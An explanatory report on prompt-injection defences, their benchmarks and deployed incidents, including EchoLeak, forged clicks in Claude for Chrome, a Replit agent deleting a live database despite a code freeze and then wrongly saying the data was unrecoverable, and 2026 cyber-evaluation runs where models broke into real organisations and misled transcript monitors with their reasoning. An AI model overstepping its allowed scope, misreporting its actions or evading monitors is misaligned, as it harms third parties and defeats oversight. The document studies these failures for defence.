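A serious weakness in the table is an attack that got detailed answers to more than five of eight forbidden questions.

| System | Computing cost (older design = 100) | Serious weaknesses found | Attack attempts | Real traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Older design, rebuilt | 100 | 13 | 695,000 | 0.073% |
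| Prompt and reply judged together | 150 | 2 | 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Small classifier first, then large | 27.8 | 5 | 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Probe first, then large classifier | 3.5 | 1 | 198,000 | 0.050% |

The clearest result is the drop in computation. If the older design adds roughly 24% to the computation needed to run a model, as it did in 2025, the final version would add less than 1%, although the two papers used different models. The final version's refusal rate was also lower, at 0.05%. Cunningham and colleagues compare this with the 0.38% from 2025, but their own rebuilt copy of the older design refused only 0.073%, so the improvement is smaller than their comparison suggests. These rates include any justified refusals, so the rate of wrongful refusals is somewhat lower.

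The robustness ranking is based on very few weaknesses. At the older design's rate, testers would find an average of about 3.7 serious weaknesses in 198,000 attempts. If attempts were independent, testers would find one or none about 12% of the time by chance. Testers found 8 weaknesses in 993,000 attempts across the three newer systems, compared with about 19 expected at the older design's rate. This combined result is better evidence that judging the prompt and reply together helps, though some test conditions also changed.

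Nobody in the bounty programme found a universal jailbreak for the system in the third row, but experts outside the programme found some with substantial effort and automated tools. Whether a filter is broken in a test therefore also depends on who tries and what tools they have.

These results do not carry over directly to the email assistant. Detailed instructions for making a chemical weapon are forbidden no matter who asks for them, but whether a request is an injection depends on who wrote it and what the user wants, and a detector often lacks that information.

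### A check in application code

*Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (Deep, Emmons and colleagues, 2026) compared nine set-ups in over 20,000 attacks. Most of the researchers work for Swept AI, a company that sells security testing for AI systems. The team put three secrets, including a database access ID, into a model's system instructions. An adaptive program posed as a user and tried to extract them, with ten attempts per round. The researchers scored each reply from 0 to 1 by how much it revealed and counted scores of 0.9 or more as critical.

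| Defence | Round of the first critical leak |
|---|---|
| Filter on incoming text | 39 |
| Security rules in the system instructions | 49 |
| Delimiters around the user's text | 84 |
| Priority levels for instructions | 247 |
| Security rules at the start and end of the prompt | 277 |
| Check on outgoing text | None in 500 |
| All of these together | None in 500 |

The other two set-ups were a model without any defence, which leaked all its instructions within 25 rounds, and a model with every defence except the check on outgoing text. Short tests would have been misleading, because after 25 rounds the model with rules at the start and end of its prompt had leaked only a fragment of its instructions, with a score of 0.05.

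The check on outgoing text is ordinary code that blocks any reply containing a piece of the system instructions. Deep and colleagues report no leaks in 15,000 further attempts, whether the check ran alone or with the other defences. They conclude that application code must enforce security boundaries, because the model is the component under attack.

That conclusion is reasonable, but the property they checked is very narrow. The code looks for exact copies of known text, and the scoring used the same kind of match. The researchers acknowledge that if a reply revealed a secret in reworded or encoded form, the code would let it through and they would not count it as a leak. The experiment was therefore almost certain to find zero leaks. The check also does nothing about harmful tool calls or false statements.

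The combination without this check did better than the paper's summary suggests. It leaked in 23 of 5,000 attempts, but no reply scored above 0.10. Since a single secret scores 0.30, none of these replies contained a secret. Several unreliable defences together kept the secrets safe for 500 rounds, but there is no guarantee that they would have done so for 5,000 rounds.

### What zero leaks in 15,000 attempts can prove

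Suppose that every attempt has the same probability *p* of causing a leak, whatever happened in the others. The probability of no leaks in 15,000 attempts is then (1 − *p*)<sup>15,000</sup>. To find the highest leak rate that is still compatible with the result at 95% confidence, we set this probability to 5%:

(1 − *p*)<sup>15,000</sup> = 0.05, so *p* = 1 − 0.05<sup>1/15,000</sup> ≈ 3/15,000 = 0.02%.

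If attempts leaked at a rate of 1 in 5,000 (0.02%), 15,000 attempts would produce three leaks on average, and there would be no leaks only 5% of the time. At any higher rate, seeing no leaks would be even less likely.

This reasoning works for accidents, such as a model that occasionally repeats part of its instructions to an honest user. It fails for an adaptive attacker, because each attempt builds on the earlier ones and *p* does not stay the same. The security rules at the start and end of the prompt prevented critical leaks for 276 rounds, or 2,760 attempts, which gives an upper bound of 0.11% by the same formula. A critical leak came in the next round. One leak in about 2,770 attempts is still below the bound, but an attacker who has found a message that works can send it again, and the chance of success on the next attempt may then be close to 100%.

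The bound also applies only to the attacker in the test. When Kurakin and colleagues used Gemini 3.6 Flash to attack Gemini 4 Argon, Flash failed in all 100 scenarios with up to 150 attempts at each. For as many as 15,000 failed attempts, the formula would again give a bound of about 0.02%. With the same limit on attempts, Gemini 4 Argon as the attacker succeeded in 13 of the scenarios, and in 34 when they raised the limit to 320.

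If the code that checks outgoing text blocks every exact match, it gives a deterministic guarantee against exact copies. That is a better argument for the check than the 15,000 attempts, but the attempts are still useful for testing the code for bugs, like the one that let 128 extra tokens through in Anthropic's trial.

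## Experiments on permissions and information-flow labels

Researchers attack rule-based checks on actions even when a proof covers the checks, because the code may have bugs and the rules may have gaps. They also measure how much useful work the checks prevent, which they cannot learn from a proof.

### Attacks on FIDES

Costa and colleagues built FIDES, a planner that labels data and checks the labels before each tool call. They tested it in AgentDojo's four simulated workplaces with OpenAI's GPT-4o and its reasoning model o1, and averaged the results over five runs. All the attacks followed one fixed template, which assumes that the attacker knows the agent's tools.

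AgentDojo has no labels, so the researchers added them. They inferred an email's readers from its addresses and marked a field as untrusted if at least one attack in the benchmark uses it. For example, they marked every email body as untrusted because some attacks hide text there.

Each tool then received a policy. The agent can make a payment only if it decided to do so before reading anything untrusted. It can send an email under the same condition, or if every recipient is allowed to read the contents and the email includes no untrusted link. The payment rule checks only the decision to call the tool, not the labels of the arguments, so an account number taken from an untrusted file could still reach the payment tool. No attack in the benchmark succeeded that way against FIDES. A company would probably want a stricter rule that also checks the argument labels, but that rule would block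 more tasks than the figures below suggest.

With GPT-4o and no checks, 152 injections succeeded against a basic agent and 21 succeeded against FIDES, which still hides untrusted text in variables when its checks are off. With checks on, no injection succeeded against either agent.

These are corrected figures. AgentDojo's own scoring gave 160 successes against the unprotected basic agent. With checks on, it still gave 20 against the basic agent and 3 against FIDES. Costa and colleagues inspected the successes by hand and removed three kinds:

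- AgentDojo sometimes recorded a success as soon as the agent requested a tool, even though the check then blocked the call.
- The policy allowed some of the actions, such as creating a calendar event with no participants.
- Some attacks only altered text. One made the agent recommend a place of the attacker's choosing to a user who was planning a trip.

The first correction fixes a scoring error, but the other two depend on what counts as a breach. A traveller who books a bad hotel because of a planted recommendation has a legitimate complaint. Costa and colleagues state that they do not protect against such attacks. But the altered text keeps its untrusted label, so an application could warn the user or withhold the text.

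The zero therefore means no injection broke the policy. If the labels cover every field the attacks use, a working check must produce this result, so the experiment mainly tests the code.

### Tasks lost to the checks

The effect on task completion is more informative because nobody could have worked it out in advance. The table shows the percentage of tasks completed when there was no attack.

| Workplace | Basic agent, no checks (GPT-4o) | Basic agent, checks (GPT-4o) | FIDES, checks (GPT-4o) | FIDES, checks (o1) |
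|---|---|---|---|---|
| Email, calendar and files | 75.0 | 37.0 | 59.0 | 64.5 |
| Travel | 70.0 | 73.0 | 41.0 | 68.0 |
| Banking | 98.8 | 37.5 | 52.5 | 56.2 |
| Slack | 93.3 | 20.0 | 47.6 | 54.3 |

The basic agent fails most banking and Slack tasks because the checks block it once it has read an untrusted field. FIDES completes some of them by hiding such fields in variables. Travel tasks are an exception. Many need only tools that may run in an untrusted conversation, so the checks don't block the basic agent, while GPT-4o struggled to use FIDES's variables.

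Many of the remaining failures are intended. Several banking tasks ask the agent to read a file and do what it says, such as changing the user's details, and the check cannot distinguish a genuine file of this kind from an attack. Other failures came from GPT-4o's mistakes. It mixed up variable names, and in one task it fetched a list of Slack channels it did not need, which made the conversation untrusted.

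o1, the stronger model, made fewer such mistakes than GPT-4o. With checks on, FIDES completed 8 percentage points more tasks than the basic agent on average with GPT-4o, and 16 points more with o1. A better model could improve on o1 more in some workplaces than in others. Costa and colleagues expected an ideal model in FIDES to complete all the data-independent tasks, whose tool calls an agent can plan in advance. These make up about 56% of the banking tasks and 57% of the Slack tasks, and o1 had almost reached both figures. In the other two workplaces they make up at least 90%, which left plenty of room for improvement.

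The match is partly luck, because the benchmark gives credit for guesses. In one task, the agent had to change the user's password if it found a suspicious transaction. It passed by judging the transaction on its amount alone, without opening the untrusted description.

### Counting approvals

GPT-4o and o1 date from 2024, and a later study from largely the same Microsoft team used newer models, up to GPT-5. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) argued that completion rates undervalue enforced limits, because an unprotected agent's score assumes that it may do anything without asking. Many products don't allow this. GitHub Copilot's chat assistant, for instance, lets the agent read without permission but asks the user to approve other tool calls. Comparing the unprotected agent's score with that of a protected agent that never asks therefore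 assumes unlimited human help for the first agent and none for the second.

Kolluri and colleagues instead propose measuring both the share of tasks that an agent completes with at most *k* human approvals and the total number of approvals across all the tasks it completes. In their tests, the basic agent asked for approval before every consequential action, while agents with labels asked only when an action failed the policy check. The table gives the results for GPT-5 on AgentDojo.

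| Agent | Completed with no approvals | Completed with at most one | Completed with no limit | Total approvals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | 35.1% | 63.2% | 72.3% | 52.0 |
| Basic with labels | 43.4% | 66.2% | 72.3% | 40.4 |
| FIDES | 57.1% | 72.7% | 78.9% | 41.3 |
| Prudentia | 72.7% | 79.5% | 80.0% | 7.3 |

Prudentia, the researchers' new agent, uses the same enforcement as FIDES, but its instructions specify which labels and policies apply, so the model can look for a plan that complies. The model must also state its plan before it opens a variable. The agent can ask the user to endorse a piece of data instead of approving each action that follows. If a harmless email from an untrusted source contains a ten-item to-do list, the user can endorse the email once instead of approving ten tool calls.

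The argument is convincing for a company that already requires a person to approve every payment or email. For that company, the relevant change is the rise in tasks that run without interruption, from 35.1% to 72.7%. A company that lets its agents act freely would not get fewer interruptions, and the older comparison still describes what it would lose.

The total number of approvals alone can mislead, because it leaves out tasks that the agent failed. With GPT-4o, FIDES needed 7.8 approvals and completed 56.3% of the tasks, while the basic agent needed 59.4 and completed 72.2%. Prudentia completed fewer tasks without approvals than FIDES did with that model (42.5% against 50.3%), so planning around a policy seems to require a fairly capable model. Prudentia also cost more. In the banking workplace, a task with GPT-4o cost about 3.9 cents for Prudentia, 1.5 cents for FIDES and 0.4 cents for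 the basic agent with labels, though the researchers had not tried to reduce the cost.

The study also assumes that people decide correctly. It did not measure whether real users would spot a hostile sentence in an email before endorsing it. Endorsing a hostile email could matter more than approving one bad action, because the agent would then treat the whole email as trusted.

On WASP, a benchmark of simulated GitLab and Reddit sites, Prudentia stopped every attack and needed no approvals. Attacks diverted the basic agent in 15% to 61% of cases, depending on the site and model. Prudentia also completed at least as many tasks as the basic agent in every setting. But the user only asked the agent to post a comment or upvote a post, which it could do without reading anything a stranger had written.

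### Sandboxes and the command line

Coding agents pose a harder problem, because they run commands whose effects nobody can predict from the text. A short command may start a program that reads hundreds of files and contacts several servers. *Flowsh* (Kim, Trampert and colleagues, 2026) describes a command-line tool that records which files a command opens and which servers it contacts as it runs, and combines their labels. The tool holds back file changes until the command finishes, then applies them if the policy allows. Network requests need a check before they are sent, because they can't be recalled.

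The researchers tested Flowsh with GPT-6.2 Sol, a recent OpenAI model, on 17 office tasks and 19 attacks. They gave the attacker full control of the model's output once the attacker's text reached its input, whether or not the text would have deceived the model. This is harsher than any real injection, so it removes the usual doubt about whether a cleverer message would have worked.

The experiments compared Flowsh with three sandboxes and a simpler labelling scheme. The lax sandbox allows everything. The standard one combines two of Claude Code's profiles, which protect important configuration files and limit network access to common sites. The strict one makes all files read-only and lets commands reach only package repositories, from which programmers download software. The simpler labelling scheme treats the output of every command as untrusted and confidential. The experiments included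 one setting with an ideal approver, who answered every request correctly, and another with no approver.

| Set-up | Tasks completed, with approver | Approvals per completed task | Tasks completed, no approver | Attacks that succeeded, no approver |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lax sandbox | 96.1% | 6.7 | 94.1% | 100% |
| Standard sandbox | 76.5% | 5.7 | 76.5% | 7.7% |
| Strict sandbox | 47.1% | 0 | 47.1% | 0% |
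| Simple labels | 60.8% | 1.8 | 35.3% | 0% |
| Flowsh | 88.2% | 1.2 | 58.8% | 0% |

The standard sandbox's 7.7% failure rate comes from a gap in its rules, which left a configuration file unprotected. One attack wrote to that file and worked in all three runs, while the other attacks never worked. An attacker who knew of the gap could expect to succeed every time.

Kim and colleagues also split Flowsh's results by the kind of data each task needs. Without an approver, it completed all 18 runs that used only trusted data and all 6 that used untrusted but public data, but only 6 of the 27 that needed both untrusted and confidential data. With an approver, it completed 21 of those 27, with about 2.5 approvals per completed task. If the email assistant reads strangers' messages alongside confidential ones, its tasks also need both kinds of data, so its owner can expect either approval requests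 or failures.

On Terminal-Bench, a set of 89 command-line tasks, the loss in task completion was smaller. Flowsh without an approver completed 61.8% of runs, compared with 77.9% for the lax sandbox and 2.2% for the strict one. Some of the loss is unrelated to security policy. Flowsh stops every program when its command ends, so tasks that need a server to keep running fail. Tasks also took 17% to 34% longer with Flowsh.

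With the ideal approver, no attack succeeded against any of the five set-ups, including the lax sandbox, because the approver never made a mistake. Flowsh helps by giving a real approver fewer chances to make one. In 39 of 45 attack runs, its first request for approval was about the attack itself. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that they have not tested whether Flowsh's explanations help people decide.

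### Labels that spread

Flowsh stores labels with the files, so the labels persist across sessions. This prevents an attacker from evading the labels by hiding text in a file and waiting for a new conversation, but restrictions also accumulate and can spread from one agent to another.

In *The Limits of Information-Flow Control Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, Gregory, Domico and colleagues (2026) simulated this spread without a language model. Each task consisted of up to 20 tool calls shared among the agents. Some calls introduced a sensitive label, which passed to every agent that later received or relayed the data. The researchers measured the share of calls that introduced a sensitive label or ran under one, as a stand-in for lost usefulness.

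How the agents were connected made some difference. With five agents and four sensitive calls, routing messages through a central coordinator raised the share by about 5 percentage points compared with linking agents directly wherever the task required it. Giving the sensitive tools to only a few agents helped too. Adding agents reduced the spread, but in the most densely connected designs the number of links to monitor grew with the square of the number of agents. No arrangement eliminated the loss, so Gregory and colleagues conclude that systems also need controlled ways to relax labels. Endorsement in Prudentia is one such way. The simulation cannot show how many real tasks would fail, because a sensitive label blocks a call only if the policy forbids it.

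### Tasks that an agent cannot plan in advance

Li, Wen and colleagues (2026) argue in *AgentDyn* that AgentDojo makes designs that commit to a plan early look better than they are, because by their count only 6 of its 97 tasks require the agent to change its plan. Costa and colleagues' broader category, tasks that depend on the data, includes about 20 of the 97. All 60 AgentDyn tasks require replanning, and in each the agent also meets at least one helpful instruction from a third party, such as a shop's request to log in before paying.

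The researchers tested four designs that limit an agent's actions. Tool Filter has the model choose the tools it will need before it sees any data. CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues proposed in 2025, turns the request into a fixed program and tracks labels through it. Progent, the permission language, can update its rules during the task. DRIFT starts from a plan but lets a validator approve departures from it. The table shows task completion without an attack and the attack success rate for two of the models.

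| Defence | Completed, GPT-4o | Attacks succeeded, GPT-4o | Completed, Gemini 2.5 Pro | Attacks succeeded, Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 53.3% | 37.8% | 51.7% | 20.6% |
| Tool Filter | 8.3% | 4.2% | 1.7% | 0% |
| CaMeL | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Progent | 6.7% | 1.7% | 25.0% | 1.6% |
| DRIFT | 30.0% | 0.8% | 36.7% | 1.1% |

CaMeL's scores of zero follow from its design, because a fixed program cannot respond to a login request it was not written to handle. An agent that makes no progress on its task is also hard to exploit. Tool Filter failed for a similar reason, because it removed tools that turned out to be necessary. Li and colleagues attribute Progent's losses to the larger number of tools, which made it hard to set accurate permissions. Errors built up until the rules blocked nearly everything useful.

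The benchmark is harsh because every task needs replanning, which is surely not true of office work in general, and because the researchers told the agents not to ask the user for confirmation. Kolluri and colleagues' results suggest that a few approvals would let the agents complete some of the tasks they failed. Ordinary work probably falls somewhere between AgentDojo and AgentDyn, but nobody has published figures on where.

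### Policies and labels outside the laboratory

The most favourable results for labels come from teams that designed the system, wrote its policies and set its labels. In *APPA*, Kravchenko, Liventsev and colleagues (2026) tested labels under less favourable conditions. They set up two versions of FIDES from Microsoft's published agent framework and ran them with GPT-5.6 Luna, DeepSeek V4 Flash and Gemini 3.7 Flash. They left out AgentDojo, partly because its fixed attacks no longer work on leading models.

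On AgentThreatBench, a set of 24 tasks, at most 3.3% of attacks succeeded against either version under ordinary instructions. When the instructions encouraged the agent to obey text it found, 5% to 31% succeeded. In one version, the policy did not cover the route from the agent's stored memory to its reply to the user, and 103 of 150 attacks through that route succeeded. On the researchers' own benchmark of company workflows, 26% to 35% of attacks succeeded, only slightly fewer than the 30% to 40% in comparison runs with permissive policies.

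APPA, the researchers' own system, let no attacks through in 1,320 runs. When it blocks an action, it reports what would make the action allowed, and it can read untrusted data in a temporary copy of the conversation that returns only a restricted answer. It completed 87% to 91% of the company workflows, compared with 36% to 46% for the FIDES versions.

The comparison deserves some suspicion because the corresponding author works at Archestra, a vendor, and the team configured its rival's policies as well as its own. Kravchenko and colleagues concede that the FIDES policies did not express several rules that their benchmark tests, such as the exact permitted recipient. A FIDES expert would presumably have done better, but most companies will not have one. As *SPA* (2026) points out, the guarantees of systems with richer policies depend on someone writing a correct and complete policy for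 each tool.

*The Devil is in the Context* (2026) reports that 2.5% of newly generated attacks succeeded against CaMeL, compared with 17.5% against an agent with no defence. CaMeL's enforcement may still have worked in those cases, because a benchmark may record a successful attack when the policy permits the effect, as AgentDojo did with FIDES. CaMeL completed 27.5% of the tasks. PromptArmor, a filter that uses a language model to find and remove injected instructions, completed 90% but let 7.5% of attacks through. Many companies would accept the extra attacks for the higher completion rate if the attacks were not adaptive.

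Labels raise the same difficulty as policies. Costa and colleagues marked as untrusted exactly the fields that the benchmark's attacks use, but no company has such a list for its own data. If an outsider can write to an unmarked field, such as the name of an attachment, the check will treat the outsider's text as trusted. Marking every such field would close the gap but block more work. Even a careful choice can be wrong. On Terminal-Bench, Kim and colleagues labelled package repositories as trusted, although strangers can publish software on many of them.

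All the tasks were simulated, with tidy data and known right answers. None of the studies had a company's staff label their own mailboxes and files, so nobody has measured how many gaps staff would leave in the labels or how much useful work closing those gaps would block.

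## What has happened in deployed systems

In a simulated office, researchers decide which data is hostile and what counts as a failure. Companies that sell agents cannot set these conditions, and incident reports show which of their assumptions were false. The reports cannot give a failure rate, because companies rarely publish how many attacks their checks stopped and nobody can count the successful attacks that went unnoticed. Many of the reports also come from security researchers who were looking for weaknesses, so they show that an attack was possible, not that it harmed anyone.

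### An email that could make Copilot leak data

Microsoft 365 Copilot answers questions using a company's emails, documents and chats. In January 2025, researchers at Aim Labs told Microsoft that an outsider could steal data from Copilot by sending an employee a single email. The attack worked if Copilot retrieved the email while answering a later question, and the employee did not have to click anything. Microsoft finished fixing the weakness, which the researchers named EchoLeak, in May, and the researchers published their findings in June, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Microsoft 365 Copilot*.

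Reddy and Gujral's *EchoLeak* describes safeguards that failed one after another. A classifier meant to recognise injected instructions let the email through. Code that removed outside links from Copilot's answers missed some ways of writing them. The application also loaded images automatically, and the rule limiting which servers it could contact had a gap. An image request can carry data in its address, so whoever receives the request also receives the data.

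The classifier was the only statistical defence. The other safeguards were ordinary code, and they failed because their rules did not cover every route by which data could leave, a danger Schneider pointed out in 2000. Willison (2025) wrote in *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration* that he had already seen variants of the attack in a dozen products, all of which combined access to private data, exposure to hostile text and a way to send data out. He calls this combination the "lethal trifecta".

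Reddy and Gujral call EchoLeak the first real-world exploit of its kind, though the attack was a demonstration against a real product. SC Media's *Microsoft 365 Copilot ‘zero-click’ vulnerability enabled data exfiltration* reports that, according to Microsoft, nobody had exploited the weakness in the wild.

### Forged clicks and trusted files

*AI agent security* (Constantin, 2026) describes four findings that separate research teams published within about ten days in July 2026. One concerns Claude for Chrome, a browser extension that lets Claude read and act on web pages. The extension has nine built-in tasks that start when the user clicks, and some read the user's email, documents or calendar. Researchers at Manifold Security found that the extension did not check whether a click came from a person, so another extension could fake one.

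Constantin writes that any installed extension could do this, but The Hacker News (2026) reports that the rogue extension must already be able to run code on Claude's website. In May, after an earlier flaw, Anthropic had limited outside callers to the fixed set of tasks. Malwarebytes' *Claude for Chrome flaw could let rogue extensions access your Gmail* explains that this fix did not restrict who could request those tasks.

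The control layer accepted a request that the user had never made, and information-flow designs such as FIDES treat the user's request as trusted. The attack therefore did not need to deceive the model. The user still had to approve the forged task in the default mode, but in "Act without asking" mode it ran without asking for approval.

The other three findings undermined different assumptions: that an agent's stored memory is trustworthy, that a connector to an outside service stays as it was when the user approved it, and that nobody has tampered with the model. Labels that stay attached to stored data, as in Flowsh, would help with the memory problem. Users should have to approve a connector again when it changes. Neither measure helps much if the model is compromised.

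Coding agents have a similar problem with a software project's settings files. According to Check Point Research's *AI Security Report 2026* (2026), a hidden setting could make Claude Code run an attacker's command as soon as a developer opened the project. Another flaw let attackers redirect a session through their own server and capture access keys. Anthropic has fixed both. The fault was again in the control layer rather than the model, because the control layer treated project settings as if they came from someone the developer trusted. Months later, self-spreading malware installed itself in Claude Code and other coding tools, so attackers have used this general route in practice.

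More conventional injections also still work against products. In August 2026, the security company Zenity showed that emails and posts on X could hijack Claude in Chrome and OpenAI's Atlas browser. The results included account takeovers and unauthorised purchases on Amazon. Zenity had told both companies months earlier, but the weaknesses remained unpatched, according to SecurityWeek's *Zero-Click AI Browser Hacking*. By then, OpenAI was about to close Atlas.

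### A deleted database and no attacker

In July 2025, a coding agent from the company Replit deleted a live database with no attacker involved. Jason Lemkin, founder of the business software community SaaStr, was building an application with the agent and described the incident in public posts. He had declared a code freeze and told the agent to change nothing without permission, but it ran a command that erased records on more than 1,200 executives. The agent then told Lemkin that the data could not be restored, though he was able to recover it.

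The code freeze existed only as text in the model's input, and the agent had the access it needed to change the live database. Information-flow labels would probably not have helped, because the agent was apparently working from Lemkin's own instructions and data, which a designer would label as trusted. A database permission that denied the agent write access would have been enough to block the command. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, apologised and announced that the company would separate development databases from live ones and add a mode in which the agent can only plan. Nobody has established why the agent ran the command, but separating the databases works whatever the cause.

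### Tests that reached real organisations

The best-documented cases of 2026 happened in tests. Before releasing a model, developers measure how well it can hack. They often use capture-the-flag exercises, in which the model must break into a machine in a fictional scenario and find a hidden piece of text. On July 21, OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had escaped from an isolated test environment and entered the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models and data. Anthropic then examined 141,006 of its own test runs. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), which it published on July 30, describes three cases in which Claude models broke into real organisations' systems.

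Anthropic found a fourth case in August. It then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no others of similar severity. In September, it published a longer analysis, *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*.

| Model | What it did | How it ended |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7, in four runs | Attacked a real company with nearly the same name as the fictional target, copied user records and deleted some | The company's system stopped responding |
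| Claude Mythos 5 | Uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public repository for Python software, and used credentials stolen from one of the 15 systems that installed it | PyPI's security systems removed the package after about an hour |
| An internal research model | Scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application | The model concluded that the target was real and stopped |
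| An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | Broke into an outside organisation's machine and read one person's personal information | The run used up its token budget |

All four cases happened in exercises from the same outside partner, Irregular. The prompts told the models that they had no internet access, but because of a misunderstanding between the two companies, the test machines were connected to the internet. The statement in the prompt had no effect on the network, and it may have done harm by giving the models a reason to regard real systems as part of a simulation. No prompt specified which systems a model was allowed to attack.

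A run with the early version of Opus 4.6 exposed another fault in the control layer. The model accidentally made its target unreachable, then tried to abort because the task had become impossible. The abort command failed, again because of a misconfiguration, so the software kept prompting the model for another action. The model tried to abort seven more times during the run, and between attempts it looked for other ways to reach the target.

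Anthropic acknowledges in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had largely relied on a single layer of defence, the configuration of the test environment. It now asks outside testers to verify before every evaluation that the environment is sealed, confirm that each task can be solved, and run a monitor that can end the evaluation. Prompts should also state limits as instructions ("You should not access the internet") rather than as claims about the environment, which may be false.

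Other developers' boundaries failed in different ways. OpenAI's models found and exploited an unknown flaw in an environment that was meant to be sealed, so a correct configuration would not have been enough. Meta and Google also confirmed that their models had entered real companies' systems during tests, as CNN reported in August 2026 and The Indian Express in September. In a case that the UK AI Security Institute reported on August 4, the testers had deliberately given Mythos 5 internet access, so the unauthorised actions that followed are evidence of the model's conduct more than of a broken boundary.

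### The models' conduct

In July, Anthropic called its own cases "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure". By September, it had concluded that the models had also behaved badly, by interpreting evidence in whatever way justified carrying on, which Anthropic calls biased reasoning, and by pursuing a narrow task recklessly.

Some of the evidence comes from experiments in which researchers restarted a model from a point in the original run, sometimes after editing what it had seen. Early in its run, Mythos 5 had reasoned that uploading the package would be wrong if the internet were real. It then decided that the internet was simulated, partly because the systems gave the year as 2026. Copies of Mythos 5 that saw the same tool results without the earlier context were much more likely to recognise them as coming from real systems. When researchers made the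 evidence of a real network clearer, the model mentioned possible harm more often, but its behaviour changed little. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous.

Opus 4.7 made a different mistake. When researchers interrupted it to ask, it said that the company was real in 89% of its answers, but it also said that it was authorised to enter the company's system in 75% of them. The researchers then varied what it saw before it acted.

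| Evidence added to the run | Share of re-runs in which Opus 4.7 acted on the real system |
|---|---|
| None | 69% |
| A registration record showing that the company was real | 67% |
| A notice on the system that access was not permitted | 23% |
| A note from the operator prohibiting access | 0% |

A clear statement of scope would therefore probably have prevented this attack, even with the network open. It would still have depended on the model following it, as the code freeze at Replit did. The instruction worked in every re-run of one scenario, but that is only statistical evidence that it would work again. Disconnecting the network would have blocked the attack regardless of the model's output.

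In July, Anthropic had taken some comfort from the fact that the internal research model, the newest of the three, stopped by itself. When researchers restarted it from the point where it had stopped, it stopped again in only about 5.5% of re-runs, so the original decision may have been mostly luck.

Anthropic also built simulated exercises that could be solved only by going outside the permitted scope. Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action in 82% of runs, compared with 31% for Claude Opus 5 and 33% for Mythos 5.1. The newer models did so only after correctly stating that the environment was simulated, so the figures may overstate how often they would do so on a real network. Anthropic is judging its own products, but it has given METR, an independent evaluation organisation, access to the transcripts and to staff for a separate investigation.

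Anthropic believes that none of the four incidents would have happened if the environments had been isolated as intended. This is very likely right, so fixing the isolation is more urgent than changing how the models behave. The models' behavior still matters because it determines what happens when the isolation has a flaw that nobody has found, as in OpenAI's case.

### Would monitors have stopped them?

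Anthropic ran several monitors on the transcripts of the first three cases. The classifier behind Claude Code's auto mode, which reviews each proposed action before it runs, would have denied 66% of Mythos 5's actions and 55% of Opus 4.7's. It would have denied only 7% of the internal model's, possibly because it had instructions not to block intended capture-the-flag work and the run looked like an ordinary exercise.

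Another monitor, which reviews transcripts afterwards, flagged about 1% of Mythos 5's actions. When researchers removed the model's written reasoning from the transcript, it flagged about 50%. The reasoning had led the monitor to conclude that nothing real was at stake. A monitor that is itself a language model can thus be misled by the agent it watches, even without any text from an attacker. Removing the reasoning does not always help. In the internal model's case, the monitor flagged the harm only because the model had described it in its reasoning.

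The filters on Anthropic's released models would have blocked all three cases, but testers switch them off because they would also block the legitimate exercises. Anthropic's new blocking monitors catch the behaviour reliably, but engineers built them with these incidents in mind, so this is little evidence that they would catch a different kind of failure. Monitors also help only where they are switched on. In October 2026 METR reported gaps in the coverage of OpenAI's monitoring of its internal agents, which OpenAI has since addressed.

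### How common attacks are

Companies that sell security products publish most of the figures on how often attackers try to hijack agents. Check Point Research reports that detections of long malicious prompts rose about fivefold between March and May 2026, while detections of short ones stayed roughly level. In May, the long ones approached 1% of everything it observed. Long prompts are typical of agents that read web pages and documents, so Check Point considers the rise consistent with indirect injection becoming a practical threat.

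The figures are consistent with that reading but do not establish it. The chart shows a median detection rate for each month but not the number of prompts or customers it is based on. It also plots long and short prompts separately, which suggests that the 1% is a share of long prompts, not of all traffic. In addition, a detection is not a confirmed attack. A detector that wrongly flagged one harmless document in 200 would report a rate of 0.5% with no attackers, and that rate could rise if customers changed what they feed their agents. The company also has a commercial interest in the answer. A post on Check Point's community site makes a claim about the growth of indirect attacks, then offers to explain how the company protects customers against them.

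The same report states that a study of 1.2 billion web addresses found about 15,300 planted injections, but only 12,075 came from those addresses. *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (Khodayari, Acharya and colleagues, 2026) found these by searching a public archive of the web. The other 3,300 or so came from two search services that the researchers had queried for suspicious phrases, so they cannot be used to estimate prevalence.

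The 12,075 injections were on 9,676 pages (about one in 124,000) and 285 of 24.8 million hosts. Site operators placed about 81% of them on their own sites. Many seem designed to annoy or deter automated visitors, and the most common template is an instruction to return random numbers. Others are product promotions or notices that an AI system has no permission to use the page. In 5,200 trials in which 13 models had to summarise a page, they obeyed the injections at most 8% of the time when they received plain text, and about 1% or less when the page's structure was preserved.

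These results suggest that few public web pages currently contain a known form of injection, and that most of those injections would fail. But the researchers searched for 3,963 known phrases, so they would have missed attackers who used original wording, and such attackers are more dangerous. The web archive also doesn't contain private email, where an attacker can choose a particular victim. Check Point mentions separate research that confirmed ten cases on the web aimed at committing fraud, destroying data or stealing access keys.

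### The review of 100 agents

In June 2026, a claim that only 11% of AI agents "survive" a single hostile document spread through the trade press. Tech Times' *AI Agents Fail Security Test* (2026) reported it in its headline. *89% of AI Agents Are One Bad Document Away From Being Weaponized* (2026), from the security company Netskope, gave the same result as a failure rate.

Both headlines misrepresent their source, Adversa AI's *AI Risk Quadrant for Agent Security*. The reviewers used publicly available evidence to score 100 agents on how many ways an attacker could reach them, how much damage a hijacked agent could do, and what defences they had. The 11% is the share of agents that were both capable and well defended, not the share that resisted a hostile document in a test. An agent with few capabilities and little exposure would fall outside the 11% without being easy to hijack.

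These scores, based on public evidence, also depend on what suppliers chose to publish and how the reviewers weighted each factor. Help Net Security's *Only 11% of production agents pass the AI agent security bar* (2026) calls the assessment independent, but the assessment appears on the website of Adversa AI, which sells AI security services. The qualitative findings are more useful. Nearly all the agents combined private data, untrusted input and the ability to act on external systems, and customers usually had to put together the secure configuration themselves because the supplier did not ship it.

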